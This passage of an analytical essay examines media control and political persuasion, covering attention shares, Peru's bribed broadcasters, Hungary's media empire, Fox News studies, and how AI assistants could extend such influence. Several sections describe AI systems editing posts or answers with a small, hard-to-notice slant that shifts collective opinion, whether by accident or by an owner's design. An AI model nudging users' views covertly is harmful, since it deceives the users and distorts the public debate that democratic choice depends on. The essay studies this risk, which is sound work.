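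The simple formula could also give too low a figure, because it assumes credulous voters are equally common in every audience. If all 4 million credulous voters in the example watched only TV1, the channel would control 20 percent of the vote instead of 10. This worry is realistic, since Prat reports that poorer and less educated people tend to use fewer news sources.

### A baseline from 36 countries

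Kennedy and Prat's *Where do people get their news?* estimated attention shares from a 2017 online survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The leading media organisation in a country had an attention share of about 12 percent on average and never less than about 8 percent. The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives the largest lead an organisation could reduce to a tie if every voter were credulous, which is A/(1 − A) for an attention share of A. The last column gives the share of voters who would have to be credulous for the organisation to move 1 percent of the vote.

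| Organisation | People who used it | Attention share | Largest lead it could erase | Credulous voters needed to move 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, United Kingdom | 79% | 25.1% | 34 points | 8% |
| ORF, Austria | 86% | 21.6% | 28 points | 9% |
| News Corp, United States | 46% | 10.4% | 12 points | 19% |
| TF1, France | 51% | 8.6% | 9 points | 23% |
| Facebook, United States | 52% | 5.8% | 6 points | 34% |

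More Americans got news from Facebook than from News Corp, but Facebook's attention share was little more than half of News Corp's because its users followed more sources. User counts could similarly overstate AI assistants' share of attention.

Kennedy and Prat found that in every country they studied, at least one organisation could have moved 1 percent of the vote if a quarter of voters were credulous, which is enough to decide a close election. Yet these markets were not highly concentrated by the HHI, a standard measure of concentration. Computed from attention shares, it ranged from roughly 200 to 1,500, and US regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500.

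The survey recorded which sources people had used in the past week but not for how long, so Kennedy and Prat assumed that each person divided their attention equally among them. Online respondents also overstated the importance of internet sources. The highest attention share, 26.1 percent for the internet company Naver in Taiwan, deserves particular caution because Naver's listed attention share in South Korea is larger than the listed share of people who used it at all, which is impossible.

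Kennedy and Prat count a news aggregator as a separate source because its owner could change which stories the algorithm favours. By that reasoning, news read in an assistant's summary adds to the assistant's attention share rather than that of the newspaper that reported it. An assistant would need about a quarter of a country's news attention to match the BBC's share in 2017.

### How a small bias can grow

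Attention share leaves out people who hear the news second-hand, from friends or colleagues. Researchers often study how opinions pass between people using a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to this model.

Each person's opinion on an issue is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round, people form a new opinion by combining the one they started with and the opinions they see around them:

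new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions as they appear.

Here λ (lambda) measures stubbornness, from 0 for someone who copies the neighbours to 1 for someone who never changes. The weights are how much each neighbour counts, and they add up to 1.

The AI changes how people's opinions appear to others. Suppose people let an AI system polish their posts, and it moves every post a fraction k of the way toward some opinion ν. A post written to express opinion x then appears to express opinion x + k(ν − x). Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes its mind.

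Take a population with an average opinion of 0.5 and stubbornness of 0.2, and an AI system that moves posts a tenth of the way toward 0.8. A single edit changes the average post by only 0.03. After one round of reading each other's edited posts, people's average opinion is 0.524. They then write posts that start from 0.524, which the AI system edits again, and after the second round the average is 0.541. It finally settles at about 0.586, nearly three times as far from the start as one edit would have taken it. If everyone is equally stubborn and, roughly speaking, people influence others as much as others influence them, the bias grows by a factor of

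(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)k).

In the example, this factor is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9. With a stubbornness of 0.6, it would be about 0.6, so the final change would be smaller than the change from a single edit. The outcome depends heavily on how firmly people hold their opinions.

To find realistic values for the AI's bias, Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics. They told the models to preserve the original meaning, but the edits still tended to shift posts in one direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. They then simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, using the biases of Google's Gemma 3 model. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit.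 The effect was largest among users who were not very stubborn.

That multiple is the most extreme result, and a large multiple of a very small bias can still be small. The simulation was also simpler than a real network. It assigned starting opinions at random, whereas real users often follow people who agree with them. Users who adopted the AI applied it to every post and accepted every edit, and no news arrived from outside the network. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform to measure the effect directly. Platforms can also withdraw such features, as LinkedIn did in 2026 with its tool for improving posts, after more than two years of use.

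The biases in these simulations were unintended, but the mathematics would be the same for a deliberate bias. A platform that chose the AI's instructions could in effect choose ν, and each edit would be small enough for a user to overlook.

### What a ruler would want the public to think

These models do not address what someone would do if they could change public opinion cheaply. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's minds. The cost rises steeply with the number of people it has to persuade.

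An elite that may want a different policy next year benefits from an almost evenly split public, because it can then win a majority for either side at little cost. In this model, a single elite's interventions always move opinion toward an even split, or at least no further from one. A divided public is therefore compatible with successful control, though people usually associate propaganda with uniform opinion.

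When elites compete, however, a rival can win over an evenly split public just as cheaply as the ruling side can. Suppose each side values getting its policy at 10, and moving 10 percent of the public costs 10. A ruling side with more than 60 percent support is then safe for the moment, because a rival would have to spend more than 10 to bring that support down to half. If AI makes persuasion cheap enough that moving 20 percent of the public costs 10, the ruling side needs more than 70 percent to be safe. Depending on where opinion starts, cheaper persuasion can lead rival elites to make the public either more divided or more united.

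Kunievsky assumes that elites get exactly the change in opinion they pay for, that nobody resents the attempt, and that both sides have the same technology. If only the ruling side controlled the assistants, its rival would still face the old costs. The ruling side could then reach 60 percent at a lower cost than before, and would be safe once it got there.

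## Case histories: owners and governments that controlled the news

Formal models can show that silencing the press would be affordable, but historical cases are needed to show whether anyone has done it and what they gained. These cases are mostly evidence about control, conversion into power and entrenchment, because they record how someone came to dominate the news, what they did with that position and how they lost it. They provide less evidence about influence, since historians can seldom tell how many people the coverage persuaded.

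### A telegraph monopoly and a news monopoly

For much of the late nineteenth century, American newspapers got most of their national news from one agency, the Associated Press (AP), over the wires of one company, Western Union. Western Union began in 1851 and grew by buying its competitors, first small Midwestern telegraph companies from the mid-1850s, then its main eastern rival after the Civil War. By 1866 it controlled more than 90 percent of the telegraph industry, according to Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation*. The AP began in 1846 as an association of New York newspapers, and by 1867 those papers dominated a national coalition of regional press associations.

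Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) protected each other's monopolies. Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* describes an exclusive contract between them, a shared headquarters in New York, and an AP that shielded Western Union from criticism. Blondheim points out that Western Union was a household name although few Americans ever sent a telegram, while hardly anyone had heard of the AP, whose reports almost every literate American saw daily. A company whose language model runs inside other firms' assistants could be as influential and as little known as the AP was.

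The best-known story of the alliance's political power concerns the 1876 presidential election. On election night the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, seemed to have won. Lasar (2011) recounts that worried Democrats asked the New York Times, a strongly Republican paper and AP member, for the latest results. John Reid, its managing editor, realised from their question that the outcome was still open and alerted senior Republicans, who telegraphed colleagues that Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina were still in play. They had easy access to the wires because Western Union also favoured the Republicans. The Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, had another ally in his close friend William Henry Smith, who was the AP's main political operator, according to a history quoted by Wordhelp. Hayes won the presidency by one electoral vote.

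These popular retellings show fast communication among party officials more clearly than slanted news changing votes. A commission set up by Congress decided the disputed states in a party-line vote. Nobody can say whether Hayes would have lost without his friends at the two companies.

It is also hard to tell how much the alliance protected the monopoly from Congress. Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* describes that law as the start of a three-decade fight between Western Union and the federal government. Blondheim writes that Congress debated during that time whether to regulate the telegraph and the news agencies, but Western Union stayed in private hands. Friendly coverage may have helped the company, but so may a general reluctance to have the government run a business.

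The telephone did more damage to Western Union than legislation did. According to *Revolutions in Communication*, reformers disliked the company's monopoly so much that they financed Alexander Graham Bell's telephone research. In 1879 Western Union and the Bell company agreed to divide the market, with Western Union taking telegraphs and Bell taking telephones. Historians usually date Western Union's decline from this contract, according to Hochfelder's *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (2011). The telephone business also became a monopoly, so the reformers did not get the decentralised network they wanted.

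The AP kept its advantage for much longer. Its by-laws, as summarised in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), barred it from selling news to non-members and barred members from passing on their own local news. They also let members block applications from competitors, so the Chicago Tribune, for example, could keep out the new Chicago Sun. The US government sued under the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, and won. The Supreme Court upheld an order against these restrictions and let the lower court keep control of the case so it could act if the AP found other ways to discriminate.

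The AP had argued that the First Amendment protected it. The Court replied that freedom to publish does not include freedom to combine to stop others from publishing. Texas relied on the ruling to defend a law that bans viewpoint discrimination by social media platforms, in a 2022 case included in Go Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, a guide to later citations of the ruling.

The 1945 order opened the AP's membership but did not break up the agency, which then served more than 1,200 newspapers. By then, almost eighty years after the two monopolies had formed, the AP already faced rivals such as United Press. A court can undo this kind of control, but doing so may take a long time.

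### Peru: what it cost to buy the checks on power

The Peruvian case is far better documented, because Vladimiro Montesinos kept receipts for his bribes. Montesinos advised Alberto Fujimori, a political novice who won the presidency in 1990, and effectively ran the intelligence service. He paid off judges, politicians and media owners, made many of them sign contracts, and secretly filmed the meetings so that he could threaten anyone who turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts and videotapes to compare how much he paid to control each of these checks on the government. Its figures cover 1998 to 2000, when he was working to get Fujimori a third term.

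| Recipients | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Enough for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 | Enough for a majority on the court |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

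A channel's owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician. Total bribes differ by a factor of only about ten, because Montesinos bribed many more politicians and judges than broadcasters. The total for judges is partly a guess, since McMillan and Zoido had to assume what 26 of the judges received.

Montesinos's payments gave him close control of news coverage. For $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let him review each day's news before broadcast and agreed to show nothing about any candidate without his written approval. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day. Tabloids got $3,000 to $4,000 for a favourable front-page headline. He also rewarded media companies in ways that were harder to trace. The state became Peru's largest advertiser, let media companies work off unpaid taxes by running government advertisements, and helped Channel 5 with a lawsuit.

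McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, and they attribute the size of the bribes paid to channels partly to bargaining power. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bribed 17 of the 69 opposition members, five of whom stayed in their own parties as informants. No politician could hold out for more money, because Montesinos could always bribe another instead. But any one large channel he didn't bribe could expose him, so each could demand a high price, as Besley and Prat predict.

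The other reason is that television, like a newspaper's front page, informs everyone at once and so helps citizens to act together. A judge who discovers a crime cannot do that without the media. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judiciary. Their claim is that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

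Controlling the media alone is worth something, adding the judges makes it worth more, and controlling the judges alone is worthless.

The bribes are consistent with this ranking but do not prove it. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole difference in bribes, since the channels were heavily in debt, which made their owners easier to bribe. A large bribe can also reflect the recipient's bargaining power more than the harm the recipient could do.

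Montesinos also needed the courts to control the media. In 1997 Channel 2, then under its majority owner Baruch Ivcher, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos earned far more than his salary. Ivcher, an Israeli-born Peruvian citizen, later said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million. The Interior Ministry took away his citizenship, which legally barred him from owning a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Without that judge, one of the largest channels might have stayed independent.

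Montesinos did not control Channel N, a cable service that most Peruvians could not afford and that had only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to El Comercio, a financially sound newspaper whose owners valued its reputation, so they may have been unwilling to take bribes. Montesinos may also have thought the channel too small to matter. He said he did not care about El Comercio's 80,000 copies when Channel 4 reached two million people.

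In September 2000, less than four months after Fujimori's re-election, an opposition congressman played a tape at a press conference that showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly. The channels that Montesinos had bribed then showed it too, despite his threats, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

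Channel N had earlier been the only channel to broadcast an opposition candidate's press conference, and Montesinos boasted that the event "never existed". A small outlet could bring down the government when it had proof of a crime that people were eager to pass on, but it could not make up for months of missing coverage. Similarly, an independent AI assistant with few users might break a scandal but do little to counter a slant that consists of many small omissions.

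Fujimori came to power in 1990 without controlling the media, and he later gained popularity by defeating an insurgency and ending hyperinflation. By the time of the recorded bribes, he had suspended Congress once and weakened judges' job security. Montesinos used the media to prolong a rule that rested on other kinds of power. The damage to the press outlasted the government. In a 2001 poll, only 16 percent of Peruvians fully agreed that they trusted what they read in newspapers.

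### Hungary: a media empire that lost an election

Hungary's government bought much of its control of the news legally and with public money. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and held power for 16 years. Fidesz nominated every member of the council that regulates the media. The government was the country's largest advertiser, and the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor found that up to 90 percent of state advertising revenue went to outlets that supported Fidesz (ABC News, *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat*, 2026). In Besley and Prat's terms, the transaction cost of advertising was very low, because the government could openly reward outlets with taxpayers' money.

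Businessmen friendly to the government bought the outlets that advertising did not win over. In 2016 the publisher of Népszabadság, a leading opposition newspaper, closed the paper, and within weeks a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán, bought the publisher. In November 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 newspapers, websites, broadcasters and other outlets to a single body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation, though readers could still take them for separate sources. The government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

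By the end, pro-Fidesz media controlled about 80 percent of Hungary's media market. The government had also created a sovereignty protection office, which its critics saw as a tool to intimidate them, and had accused the investigative journalist Szabolcs Panyi of espionage. In *Hungary*, Komarova (2026) calls this the most severe crackdown on media freedom in the European Union.

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar that had not run in the previous parliamentary election. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives Tisza 53.2 percent of the vote and Fidesz 38.6 percent, on a record turnout of 79.56 percent. To draw level, Fidesz would have needed more than 7 percent of all voters to switch to it from Tisza.

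Orbán kept his hold on the media up to the vote. In OSCE/ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), international observers describe a media landscape "heavily skewed in practice", with a clear bias towards the government on public channels and some private ones. State advertising repeated the ruling party's messages, and the party leaders did not debate each other. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) also sent observers, and its *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* concludes that citizens "broke through a captured system".

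They could do so partly because the government never blocked every way of reaching the public. OSCE/ODIHR found that candidates could campaign freely and used Facebook heavily. Magyar's rise began with independent journalism. In February 2024 the news site 444 reported that Hungary's president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. The president resigned, and Magyar, the former husband of the justice minister who had countersigned the pardon, attacked the government in an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. These outlets played a similar role to Channel N, but they were free to watch and read.

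Voters also had concerns they knew about without following the news. OSCE/ODIHR lists rising prices and the quality of public services among them, along with corruption and energy security. The ruling party campaigned mainly on threats from Ukraine and the European Union. Propaganda may work better on distant matters such as these than on food prices, which people can check for themselves.

The electoral system then made Fidesz's defeat worse. Political Capital calls the system "heavily distorting" because it turned Tisza's 53.2 percent of the votes into 141 of 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. In a strictly proportional system, Tisza would have won about 106 seats, a majority but far short of two-thirds. The same kind of bonus had given Fidesz 135 seats in 2022.

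Fidesz's defeat in 2026 shows that dominating a country's media does not guarantee victory in a competitive election. Biased coverage may still have helped the party win three elections in a row after 2010, or kept its 2026 defeat from being larger. A market share of 80 percent is also a poor measure of attention, because someone who watched state television and followed Magyar on Facebook heard from both sides.

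The media empire could not save its owners, perhaps because it depended on the government it was supposed to protect. ABC News reports that scores of outlets and social media influencers tied to Fidesz cut back sharply or closed once the state advertising stopped. An AI company with millions of paying customers would not have this weakness, but one that depended on government contracts might.

Hungary's new government inherited some of the same means of controlling the news. It suspended news programmes on public radio and television, where viewers saw an apology for years of lying, and replaced much of the management before broadcasts resumed. Government and opposition parties now nominate equal numbers of media council members. But Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) finds that the reform of public broadcasting and the state news agency establishes independence in law while centralising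 control. The European Federation of Journalists' *Hungary* (2026) reports that a press-freedom mission visiting in November welcomed the first reforms and asked for safeguards in the next phase.

### The United States: consolidation without a single controller

American media companies have merged on a large scale, but no single owner has come to control the news. Ownership limits long prevented such control. They kept the three national television networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, from merging with each other. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits. It removed the national cap on how many radio stations one company could own, and let one company's television stations reach 35 percent of households, up from 25 percent. Clear Channel, a radio company, grew from about 40 stations before the Act to more than 1,200 a few years later.

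Ben Bagdikian, a journalist and former Washington Post editor, gave the best-known measure of the trend in his book *The Media Monopoly*. He counted about fifty companies that dominated the American media in 1983, and six in the 2000 edition. Other scholars thought this exaggerated the problem. In *Who Owns the Media?*, Benjamin Compaine calculated an HHI below 300 for the media industry as a whole in the late 1990s, very low by antitrust standards. Eli Noam studied many media industries separately and found concentration rising in some and falling in others.

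Both sides could be right, because they measured different things. Suppose that fifty equal firms share 54 percent of an industry and thousands of tiny firms share the rest. Each large firm has 1.08 percent, and together they add about 58 points to the HHI. If mergers reduce the fifty to six equal firms with the same combined share, each has 9 percent, and the total becomes

6 × 9² = 486.

The index has risen more than eightfold, which supports Bagdikian's alarm, but it is still far below the level at which regulators start to worry about a market.

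Neither figure is a good measure of control over political information. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat explains that competition authorities define a market as firms whose prices affect each other's sales. Most companies in the television market sell entertainment, so a merger between two news channels may look trivial. A newspaper and a news channel barely compete on price, so regulators may see no problem if one owner buys both, even though the public loses an independent source of news. How regulators define the market also matters for the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, since each owns a major news operation as well as film studios.

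In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, tried to measure news sources across different media. Its Diversity Index gave each medium a weight, such as 24.9 percent for radio, and divided that weight equally among the outlets in a local market. In a market with five radio stations, each counted for 4.98 percent, however many people listened to it. In New York, the New York Times counted the same as the Staten Island Advance. A federal appeals court accepted the aim but rejected the index for its "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies". An index of AI assistants that gave every brand equal weight would also ignore how many people use each one.

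Consolidation gave American owners larger businesses and lower costs. Some used their stations to promote political views, and researchers have measured the effects on votes. But the owners competed with each other and supported different parties, and none came close to the control over the news that Montesinos or Orbán held. This counts against treating a falling number of media companies as a sign that someone is about to seize power, although having fewer owners would make it easier for a government to capture the media.

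### Sequence, selection and missing comparisons

Fujimori and Orbán won office first and gained control of the media afterwards. Western Union and the AP built their monopolies through purchases and contracts, and their political influence depended on a party that was already strong. Nobody in these cases started with little money or support and rose mainly by slanting the news. The cases fit the view that controlling information helps powerful people keep their power, though not always for long.

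Media control looks more effective in other cases. Silvio Berlusconi controlled Italy's three largest private television channels when he founded a party and, within months, became prime minister in 1994, although he was also very rich. In Russia, the government took control of the main national channels in the early 2000s, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Peru and Hungary are unusually well documented partly because their governments fell, after which the tapes came out and journalists could speak freely. Deals that stayed secret are missing from the histories, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often media control succeeds.

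These case histories don't show what would have happened without control of the news. With an honest press, Fujimori might still have won in 2000, and Orbán might have lost in 2022. To estimate the difference, researchers need to compare similar places that received different media for reasons unrelated to their politics.

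## Natural experiments: how much media control changed votes

In a natural experiment, chance or geography divides people into groups almost as a lottery would, so researchers can compare them. For example, a hill may block a television signal from one valley but not the next. If the two valleys voted alike before the channel began broadcasting and differently afterwards, the channel is a likely cause. Researchers can make similar comparisons using the timing of a cable company's deal with a channel or the channel's number.

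Places with and without a channel often differ in other ways. Remote villages, for example, get poor reception and may also vote differently from cities. Researchers therefore adjust for characteristics such as income, education and past votes. They also run placebo tests, which check whether a channel appears to have changed elections held before it existed. If it does, something other than the channel probably explains the difference.

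These studies provide evidence about media influence, including how many votes it changed. They cannot show what someone who controlled every source could achieve, because each study needs a comparison group that the source being studied reached less or not at all.

### An independent channel in Russia

One of the largest effects comes from Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. State television promoted Unity, a party that the government's allies had created months earlier. NTV, the one national channel independent of the government, favoured Unity's opponents, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, compares areas with and without NTV. It estimates that the channel lowered Unity's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points and turnout by 3.8 points, and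 raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points.

The main doubt is whether the areas without NTV were comparable to those with it, since the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. A survey of individual voters makes the result more credible, because it found that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than people who didn't watch it but had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

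NTV was independent of the government but not neutral, because its owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, supported a rival party. The channel took many votes from the government's side, but Unity still came a close second, and Vladimir Putin, whom Unity backed, won the presidency three months later. The government removed the threat from NTV in 2001, when the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel.

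### Fox News among many channels

The measured effect of a new channel was much smaller in the United States in 2000, where voters had more sources of news and two long-established parties. Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Most towns had only one cable company, which had room for a limited number of channels, so residents' access to Fox depended heavily on when that company agreed to carry it.

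DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, studied 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where cable carried Fox News. They estimate that the channel shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide. Roughly 10,800 of those were in Florida, where George W. Bush's official margin of 537 votes decided the presidency. In placebo tests, towns that later got Fox had not already been moving toward the Republicans. Republican Senate candidates also gained about 0.7 points, although Fox hardly mentioned most of them. The channel therefore seems to have changed viewers' general outlook and not just their opinion of Bush.

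A small change in the total vote can mean a large effect on the few people who watched. To measure this, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate, the share of the audience not already voting Republican whom Fox convinced to do so. With their figures for turnout and party support, the formula reduces to

persuasion rate = 1.024 × (change in vote share / extra share of residents who watched).

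In one version of the analysis, Fox raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 percentage points, and its arrival on cable led an extra 12.7 percent of residents to watch at some time in a week. The persuasion rate is then 1.024 × 0.42/12.7, or about 3 percent. Counting only people who watched for a full half-hour reduces the extra audience to 3.7 percent of residents and raises the persuasion rate to about 12 percent. Across all versions of the analysis, the rate ranges from 3 to 28 percent. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about who was watching.

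The estimates also depend on the data and method. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an earlier draft, which weighted small and large towns equally and included towns with unreliable data. Martin and Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* (2017) later found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox on cable did have it. With better data, the same method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points, smaller than before but still enough to matter in Florida.

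By 2008 almost every cable subscriber could get Fox, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared places where Fox had different channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies often assigned numbers in the order that channels joined. To check that companies had not given Fox low numbers where people already liked it, the researchers looked at satellite subscribers, who all see the same national line-up. Satellite subscribers did not watch more Fox in areas where its cable number was low. Among people who watched more Fox because of its lower number, an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points. An extra 2.5 minutes of the rival channel MSNBC had no clear effect.

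Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting. They used it to estimate that without Fox on cable, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. The estimated effect grew as Fox gained viewers and moved further to the right, though the Republican candidate still lost in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that these totals were calculated by scaling up the effects of small changes in viewing. They would be too high if the first few minutes of Fox persuade people more than later ones do, or if occasional viewers are easier to persuade than loyal ones.

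According to the same model, Fox was far more conservative than it would have been if it had aimed only to maximize its audience. This is consistent with an owner giving up some viewers for political influence, but it does not prove that motive. The model also implies that cable news could influence elections substantially more if fewer owners controlled the channels.

### Influence without political content

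A media source can affect votes even if it carries no political content. Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached different parts of Italy at different times in the early 1980s. According to an early version of *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019), the network showed only light entertainment before 1985. The published paper found that Berlusconi's party did better at its first election, in 1994, among people who had received the network early. The difference was roughly one percentage point and lasted for five elections.

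The very young and the elderly, who watched the most television, account for most of the effect. People who had watched Mediaset as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, which Durante and colleagues think made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. This explanation is hard to confirm so long after the programmes aired. Early viewers may also have kept watching his channels and seen more of their political coverage later.

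Berlusconi probably did not plan the effect, since he entered politics about a decade later. The study also doesn't measure everything Mediaset did for him in 1994, because by then people in both groups could watch his channels, and any effect they had on both groups equally cancels out of the comparison.

### What changed when the controller changed

German radio offers a more direct test of control, because its effect on votes changed when control of it changed. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places where radio was more and less available. According to the study's working paper, political coverage on the radio leaned against the Nazis from 1930 until they took it over, and in those years radio cost them votes. That effect disappeared within a month of the Nazis taking control of radio in 1933.

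When the Nazis took control of radio, they gained an audience that already listened to it. Someone who took control of an AI assistant would also gain its existing users, and could change its instructions faster than the Nazis changed radio programmes.

By the election of March 1933, Hitler was already chancellor, and his government was arresting opponents and banning their newspapers. This repression could explain why votes changed more in places with good radio reception only if it was harsher there. Radio did not bring the Nazis to office, since they gained control of it through holding office. Adena and colleagues found that radio propaganda later helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

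Purchases of American television stations are a much milder form of takeover. In 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, which has a conservative reputation, bought 14 local stations from the Bonten Group. Martin and McCrain, in *Local News and National Politics*, compared changes in these stations' news with changes at other stations in the same markets, which rules out differences in local audiences or events as the main explanation. In a summary for LSE (2019), they report that the share of news about national politics rose by roughly a quarter. The extra national coverage replaced local news, and coverage also moved to the right.

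The University of Colorado Boulder (2021), however, describes a study Chris Vargo worked on that found no clear conservative shift at six stations after Sinclair took them over. The stations covered party politics less than before. With so few stations, the study could easily have missed a moderate change, but its results are a reason not to assume that every Sinclair purchase had the same effect.

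Who owns a local station seems to matter more than how large the owner is. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2026) examined purchases by the three largest owners of local stations. Sinclair cut coverage of local events by about 10 percent, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant change.

Audiences hardly responded to these changes. The researchers could rule out a fall in news viewing of more than 2 to 3 percent after a Sinclair purchase. An owner who changes the news may therefore lose few or no viewers, though viewers might react more strongly to a scandal about deliberate bias than to a gradual loss of local stories.

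The purchases also had no detectable effect on whether people knew who represented them in Congress. Martin and colleagues attribute this to competition, which federal rules preserve by generally stopping one company from owning more than one of the four most-watched stations in a market. Purchases of stations with a larger share of the local audience had larger effects on knowledge. Martin and colleagues also cite Miho, who found that Sinclair's changes affected votes for president.

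### Why the effects differ

The estimates are not measurements of one thing, so the last column of the table matters as much as the figures.

| Case | Estimated effect | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Government party down 8.9 points; main opposition parties up 6.3 | Areas with and without the channel |
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | Republicans up 0.4 to 0.7 points, or 0.26 to 0.36 with better data | Towns with and without Fox on cable |
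| Fox News, United States, 2000, 2004 and 2008 | Republicans up 0.46, 3.59 and 6.34 points | A model of each election with and without Fox on cable |
| Mediaset, Italy, 1994 | Berlusconi's party up roughly 1 point | Places with earlier and later access |
| Radio, Germany, 1930 to 1933 | Nazi vote lower; effect gone within a month of the takeover | Places where radio was more and less available |
| Sinclair, United States, 2017 | National politics up by about a quarter as a share of news; no estimate for votes | Purchased stations and others in the same markets |

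Part of the gap between Russia and the United States is probably due to audience size. A channel with few viewers can persuade many of them and still barely change the overall vote. NTV was a major national channel, while Fox's arrival on cable in 2000 led only about 3 or 4 percent of residents to watch it for half an hour a week.

Competing sources also seem to limit a channel's effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that every ten additional cable channels in a town reduced Fox's effect by 0.13 to 0.19 points. Viewers with more channels may have heard other views or just spent less time on Fox. In Russia, by contrast, NTV was the only national channel that challenged the government's account. This fits the reasoning behind attention share, which gives a source more weight when its audience has few others.

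Party loyalty matters as well. Unity and Berlusconi's party were both only months old at their first elections, so few people were used to voting for or against them, whereas most Americans in 2000 had known the Democrats and Republicans all their lives. An assistant's slant might therefore matter most when a new party is running or when voters know little about the candidates.

Trust is harder to measure. Kennedy and Prat point out that sceptical viewers may correct for a channel's bias or switch to another source. In Germany, anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak, so propaganda may do more to activate existing prejudices than to create new ones.

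Fox's effect does not seem to have faded as its reputation spread, as it should have if viewers are easiest to influence before they learn a channel's slant. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline between 2000 and 2004, and Martin and Yurukoglu's estimates grow over time. Fox's growing audience could hide some learning by viewers, but people evidently do not become immune to a slant just because it is well known.

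### From channels to assistants

An AI assistant's influence could be larger than these figures suggest. Fox's viewers could learn that it was conservative and correct for that, but a user may not know that an assistant leans one way. Assistants can also reach people who avoid political news. The Italian result suggests that even non-political use might matter over many years, although nobody knows whether help with homework would make children more or less receptive to populism. Channel numbers changed what people watched by making some channels slightly more convenient, and the company that chooses a phone's default assistant could have the same kind of influence on a larger scale.

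The reasons to expect less influence are equally good. Fox devoted whole evenings to politics, while a person might ask an assistant one political question a week. Users choose the question, can argue with the answer and can ask a rival assistant. In most democracies assistants compete with television, newspapers and social media, so the American estimates for 2000 may be a better guide than the Russian ones. Because assistants answer in private, they may also be worse than television at turning shared anger into votes.

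The comparison is also uncertain because every channel in these studies had rivals, and most of the channels studied openly took sides. Someone who controlled an assistant might instead slant it too mildly for critics to notice, which would probably persuade fewer people. But if several assistants ran on one company's model, their users would have fewer real alternatives than cable viewers had.

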